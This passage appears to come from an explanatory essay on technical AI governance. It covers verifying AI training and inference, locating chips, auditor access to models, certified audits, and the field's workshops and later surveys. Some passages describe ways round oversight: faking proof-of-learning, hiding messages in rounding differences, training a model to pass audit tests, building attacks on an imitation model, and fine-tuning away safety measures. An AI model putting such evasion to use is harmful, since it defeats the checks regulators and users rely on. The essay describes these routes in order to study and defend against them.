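The inspectors learn whether the run followed the rules, but they don't take away the model or its data. Reuel and colleagues list three obstacles: randomness in training, the difficulty of building a cluster that both sides would trust, and the lack of an efficient way to prove that a transcript for a very large model is authentic. Some attempts to solve the last problem have already failed. In 2021 Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, a method for showing that someone did the computation used to train a model, and other researchers soon found ways to fake the proofs with little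 computation. Choi and colleagues' protocol counters some of these fakes, but they tested it only on language models and against one attack at a time.

Randomness is a problem partly because of rounding. AI chips round the results of their additions, so the order of the additions matters. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. Using a different chip, or processing a different number of requests together on the same chip, may change the order and slightly change the answer. A verifier who accepts approximate matches leaves room for cheating, for example by hiding messages in the small differences.

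Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, another paper from MIRI's team, shows that for inference most of these differences are predictable. The verifier needs to know five things:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights
- how the developer divided the work among chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step

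Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of Nvidia's chips and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its results matched those of four types of chip bit for bit in the feed-forward block, one of the two main components of each layer. In the other, the attention block, there were no mismatches among 71 million intermediate values. The main exception was software that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, which Cankaya found in some compressed models.

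An exact match gives the verifier a simple pass or fail, and random sampling keeps the cost low. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, the chance that 3,200 random checks find at least one false record is 1 − 0.999^3200, or about 96%. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, so checking a huge service takes no more work than checking a moderately large one. By Cankaya's estimates, 3,200 checks a day would need at least 30 server processors, which is very little compared with a large AI data center.

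Cankaya didn't test training, which more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can choose software that fixes the order, and according to the paper this is already preferred in frontier training. Two other recent designs allow some difference between the original run and the re-run. In *SciCheck* (2026), the person training the model commits to hashes of the snapshots before a random draw selects the segments to re-run. The verifier then measures any difference against how far the weights moved during the segment. *OVIG* (2026) also re-runs randomly chosen parts, and a contractor who trains a model for someone else gets paid only if every sampled part passes. That may deter a contractor, but probably not a government. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) has a TEE compare hashes, so recomputing any step between saved snapshots must give an identical result. For layers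 where this is impossible, the developer saves a snapshot at every step, which takes more storage.

Replay alone can only test the work that a developer declares. A company could keep perfect records of its legal training runs and none of the illegal ones. Shavit's hashes on the chips are meant to expose undeclared runs. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose monitoring the data center's cables instead. Their device would hash all traffic in and out and send the verifier only the hashes. The verifier could later pick some of the hashes, and the developer would have to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Optical splitters would let the developer see everything that reaches the verifier, so the two sides wouldn't need to trust the same processor.

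This is still a design, but the authors think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out through the cables, but it wouldn't stop the work itself, and someone would still have to watch the building for other connections.

### Finding the chips

All these methods assume that the verifier knows where the chips are. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but Reuel and colleagues describe smuggling them as straightforward, and the seller can't tell where a chip goes after export. Satellite positioning can't reliably track chips because people can fake the signals.

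Response time is harder to fake. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, or 1,000 km in 5 milliseconds. If the reply arrives within that time, the chip is at most 500 km away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Real cables take detours and the chip needs time to answer, so the chip is probably much closer. Replies to several servers narrow down the area further.

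An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer, because no signal travels faster than light. Even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, the chip in this example could be at most 750 km away. That is often precise enough to show that a chip hasn't left a large country, but not to identify the building it is in. The method fails if someone copies the key to another device, so it depends on the same hardware security as attestation.

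In the verification literature, confirming where chips are located was still mainly a research proposal in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that earlier researchers consider the H100's trusted execution environment (TEE) a plausible basis for it, and in June Rahman and Tajdari wrote that work to establish whether locating chips is feasible was under way. Reuel and colleagues also mention checking that chips are still together by setting a puzzle that a large cluster in one place could solve in time but scattered chips couldn't. Physical inspection is a simpler alternative if the owner lets inspectors in.

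### How much of a model should outsiders see?

Someone outside the company needs access to a model to check whether it is safe, because a regulator can't determine that from where a chip is and what it has run. Access ranges from black-box, where auditors can only ask the model questions and read its answers, to white-box, where they can inspect its weights and internal workings. In between, a developer might show auditors the scores that the model gives to each possible next word, or let them fine-tune the model without seeing its weights.

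More access allows better audits. Casper and colleagues, whom Reuel and colleagues cite, argue that black-box tests alone can mislead and give little help in fixing the flaws they find. But even limited access carries risks. People can train an imitation on a model's answers, develop attacks against the imitation and then use them on the original. Fine-tuning can remove safety measures, and researchers have worked out part of a model's hidden structure from the scores it assigns to possible next words. According to the survey, it is still unclear which tests need which kind of access and how much risk each kind adds.

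A TEE could ease this conflict by letting an auditor run tests on the weights without seeing them. Ideally it would also hide the tests from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to pass them. The survey found early work on such protocols but no established practice.

### Audits that users can check

A company could pass an audit with one model and then serve its customers another. To prevent this, Reuel and colleagues describe a two-stage audit. In the first stage, the developer loads the whole system, including the filters on inputs and outputs, into a cluster of trusted execution environments (TEEs), where an auditor examines it. The cluster then produces a certificate that identifies this exact system, and the certificate goes into a public registry.

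In the second stage, people use the system, and each answer comes with a certificate that their software compares with the registry. If the certificate matches, the answer came from the system that the auditor examined. If the developer has changed anything, the certificate doesn't match, and the software can warn the user much as a web browser warns about an insecure site.

The developer would have to run every test and serve every user inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). Reuel and colleagues expect the extra computation to limit this method to a few critical systems. They are also unsure whether it would stop an auditor from stealing the weights. An alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could show that a company is using the audited weights without disclosing them, but such proofs still take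 too long to produce for large models.

The greater weakness is probably that developers change their models and filters often, sometimes without notice, while a thorough audit takes time. After every change, the certificate would stop matching until the auditor returned, and users who saw constant warnings would soon ignore them. The registry could accept minor updates without a new audit, but someone would have to decide what counts as minor, and even a small change to a filter can greatly affect safety.

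## How was the paper received, and what has been built on it?

The survey grew out of a shorter paper, *Position Paper* (2024), which Reuel, Lisa Soder, Bucknall and Trond Arne Undheim posted in June 2024, a month before the survey went online. They compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the available technical tools, and found large gaps between what governments wanted to do and what anyone knew how to do. *Position Paper* calls for more technical research and more technical experts in AI governance.

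Reuel, Soder and colleagues illustrate the comparison in their slides for *Position Paper*, which they presented in 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. In each example, they start from a legal text and ask what someone would need to know to carry it out. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools". To do this well, a provider would need a way to measure how thorough an evaluation is and to allow for test questions that had leaked into the training data. Outside testers would need access and infrastructure, and someone would have to decide how much to disclose about the tests.

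Their second example is the compute threshold in President Biden's executive order. They asked whether compute is a good proxy for risk, whether the government should update the threshold over time, and what counts as training compute. The European Commission has since answered the last question for its own law, mostly by making decisions. No experiment could have settled whether a failed training run should count toward a legal threshold, so filling some of the gaps in these papers seems to require official authority more than research.

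*Position Paper* ends by announcing a research agenda as the next step. The slides already contain the survey's three uses for technical work (identifying, informing and enhancing) and three of its six capacities (assessment, operationalization and verification). The survey gives less space to the half of the original argument that was about people. Reuel, Soder and colleagues wanted technical researchers to advise bodies such as the OECD, go on secondment to the EU's AI Office, work at government AI safety institutes or set up auditing firms, and noted that many could do this part-time.

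Reuel and colleagues posted the journal version of the survey on April 16, 2025, nine months after the preprint. The journal, Transactions on Machine Learning Research, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of its readers would be interested, but not how important the work is. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that other researchers find the taxonomy useful, and their later work is better evidence.

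### A name for a field

In a talk in May 2025, Bucknall described the survey as an attempt to lay out a new area that people were already talking about. The area had its own workshop at ICML in Vancouver on July 19, 2025. Four of the eight organizers had worked on the survey: Reuel, Bucknall, Soder and Robert Trager. The program, *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, Soder and colleagues, 2025), lists at least 27 contributions, and some of the presenters, including Lennart Heim and Stephen Casper, were also co-authors of the survey.

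The organizers wanted officials to attend as well as researchers. *Technical infrastructure for AI oversight*, from Soder's think tank, interface, explains why: regulators and AI companies often lack the tools to put existing policies into practice.

The second workshop took place in Seoul on July 10, 2026, according to ICML. Its listed organizers, Soder and Kevin Wei, had presented work at the first. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, they define the field in almost the same words as the survey, without citing it, and give evaluations, safeguards and access controls as examples. They write that the field still lacks a consistent venue of its own despite growing interest.

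MIRI's Technical Governance Team had six papers there, and Cankaya's paper on reproducing AI inference exactly won a best paper award. The team's interests are narrower than the survey's in that much of its work serves a particular policy, international limits on AI development, while the survey doesn't favor any policy. But the team also covers topics beyond the survey's scope, since some of the papers are hardly technical. In MIRI's summary, Peter Barnett discusses how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait too long, for instance because dangerous models are already in circulation. Aaron Scher examines how states could check each other's compliance with limits on AI research itself.

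Research activity doesn't obviously fit any of the survey's four targets, which are all parts of an AI system or of its use. Scher's options include automated reviews of training code, international search warrants and ordinary intelligence gathering. MIRI singles out another option, whistleblower protection, as easy to adopt. It requires no technical research, which makes it a slightly odd recommendation for a technical workshop, but it fits the survey authors' view that technical tools are only part of the answer.

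Outside these workshops, the survey's influence is harder to tell from coincidence. The *call for papers* for a workshop on private AI governance, meaning governance by companies and markets, mentions "technical AI governance (TAIG)" alongside AI regulation and AI safety, as though readers would recognize it. The shared abbreviation suggests a link to the survey but doesn't prove one. EasyChair's *TAIG 2026* announces a workshop in Hong Kong on November 27 and 28, 2026, but there the abbreviation stands for "Technologies for AI Governance", so the match is probably a coincidence.

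The name has caught on, but much of its traceable use comes from the survey's authors and people who work with them, as is normal for a two-year-old field. The workshops are therefore better evidence of the authors' energy as organizers than of independent agreement with their taxonomy, since people can use the name without sorting problems into the grid.

### Later surveys

Two surveys from 2026 cover some of the same topics but group them differently. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the same journal, covers only models whose weights anyone can download. It lists 16 technical challenges in training data, training algorithms, evaluations, deployment and ecosystem monitoring.

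Open-weight models need separate treatment because many of the tools in the original survey assume that the developer keeps control. A developer can't study the logs of people who run a model on their own machines, force them to keep its filters on, or withdraw a flawed model once copies have spread. A certificate from a trusted execution environment can show a user which model produced an answer, but it doesn't stop anyone with the weights from misusing them. The remaining options are mostly work before release, such as choosing the training data, and monitoring after it. Casper and colleagues say the field is at an early stage and conclude that it needs openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights.

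The other survey, by Ziosi and colleagues, came out on February 24, 2026, according to the publications list of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Bucknall is an affiliate. It follows the order in which an organization would manage a risk: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. (In risk management, evaluation usually means deciding whether a risk is acceptable, not testing a model.) Ziosi and colleagues review the literature on each stage, identify the unresolved challenges and say who is best placed to address them.

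They also classify problems by the kind of response they need, because more research won't solve all of them. They think part of the trouble is that new safety practices at AI companies don't fit established risk management and may even undermine it. That problem would be hard to place in the 2024 grid because it isn't caused by a missing tool. This survey is probably more useful than the original one to someone responsible for risk at an AI company, though less so to a cryptographer looking for a project.

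### What became of the recommendations

The survey's brief for policymakers recommends that they fund research on technical AI governance and work with technical experts when setting policy. It also recommends that government AI institutes do their own research besides testing models, and that summits and international reports give the field more attention.

The Vancouver workshop received a grant of $12,545 on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker, according to Longterm Wiki's *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop*, which copies the grant record. The money came through a request for proposals on the responsible governance of AI, so at least one funding program was open to this kind of work. But the grant was enough only for a workshop, far too small for a research program, and it didn't come from the governments the brief addressed.

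The Vancouver workshop included office hours with the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as listed in ICML's *Extended Lunch Break / Poster Session / Office Hours with UK AISI* (2025). A few weeks earlier, more than 150 technical experts, researchers and policymakers had met in Washington for a two-day conference on technical innovations for AI policy. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, intended the conference as the first in a series. Its June 2025 press release names the Foundation for American Innovation, the Center for a New American Security and the RAND Corporation as partners.

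Whether meetings change any rules matters more than how many are held. The EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content is a better test, because technical advice shaped its minimum length for watermarked text. However, that advice came from companies that would have to follow the rule.

There is less evidence on government research. Bucknall was until recently a technical advisor at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to *Benjamin Bucknall*, his profile at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. One of the survey's lead authors therefore worked with the kind of body he had written about, but having an advisor is not the same as running a research program. Evaluations probably leave the European Commission's small evaluation unit little time to develop new methods. The agendas of summits and international reports depend on governments and the scientists they appoint,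 so a workshop that researchers organize doesn't meet that recommendation, even if many officials attend.

### Objections

Reuel, Soder and colleagues raised the main political objections themselves, on a slide headed "Counterposition". One is techno-solutionism, which the survey also discusses. The others concern industry influence and are more specific to this project. Industry shapes so much of what AI researchers study and believe that governments relying on technical experts may start to think like the companies they regulate, which the presenters call cultural capture. They support this with a chart of which organizations produced the 100 most-cited AI papers. Two cruder risks are that staff move back and forth between regulator and industry, and that rules become so complicated that outsiders can't scrutinize them and lobbying gets easier.

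This could happen, for example, with the EU's rules for counting training compute. Their exemptions may be a sensible way to keep paperwork manageable or a favor to large developers, and few outsiders know enough about how developers use their compute to tell which.

The objection is a problem for *Position Paper*, which calls for more technical people in government, because many of those people have worked for AI companies or hope to. In his 2025 talk, Bucknall responded that policymakers should set the goals and technical experts should determine what is feasible, with information flowing in both directions. In principle, this leaves the political choices to people who answer to voters.

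A judgment about feasibility can also settle the political question. Lawmakers who took the survey's pessimistic assessment of watermarks as final might have dropped the EU's marking duty. But the survey considered whether a watermark could withstand deliberate removal, and a government might reasonably accept one that works when people don't try to remove it. An official would need some technical knowledge to notice that these are different standards. This case supports the request for experts inside government, provided they don't all come from the same place.

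Another weakness is that the authors don't say which problems to work on first. *Position Paper* disclaims any attempt to set priorities, and Reuel and colleagues call the survey an "incomplete catalog". That is reasonable for researchers, who can choose a problem that suits their skills. It is less helpful to funders, whom Reuel and colleagues also name as intended readers and who can't pay for work on all 101 questions. Ziosi and colleagues go further by naming who should act on each problem, but they don't say which problem should come first.

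The problems could be ranked partly by how they depend on each other. Proving a chip's location, attesting to what it has run and certifying that users get the audited model all fail if someone can extract the secret key from the hardware. Better protection for those keys would help with several problems, whereas better text watermarks would help with one. A funder might still prefer watermarks because a law already requires them, but knowing the dependencies would at least let the funder see what it was giving up.

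The boundary between technical AI governance and AI safety has, if anything, become less clear since the survey. The call for papers on private governance lists the two fields separately, but Soder and Wei count safeguards as technical AI governance, and Casper and colleagues describe their 16 challenges as problems of model safety even though many would fit into the survey's grid. This hardly matters to individual researchers, who can send the same paper to either kind of venue, but it matters more for the recommendations about funding and government research. A government could relabel the safety research it already pays for as technical AI governance and report that it had followed the advice, even if nobody worked on verification.
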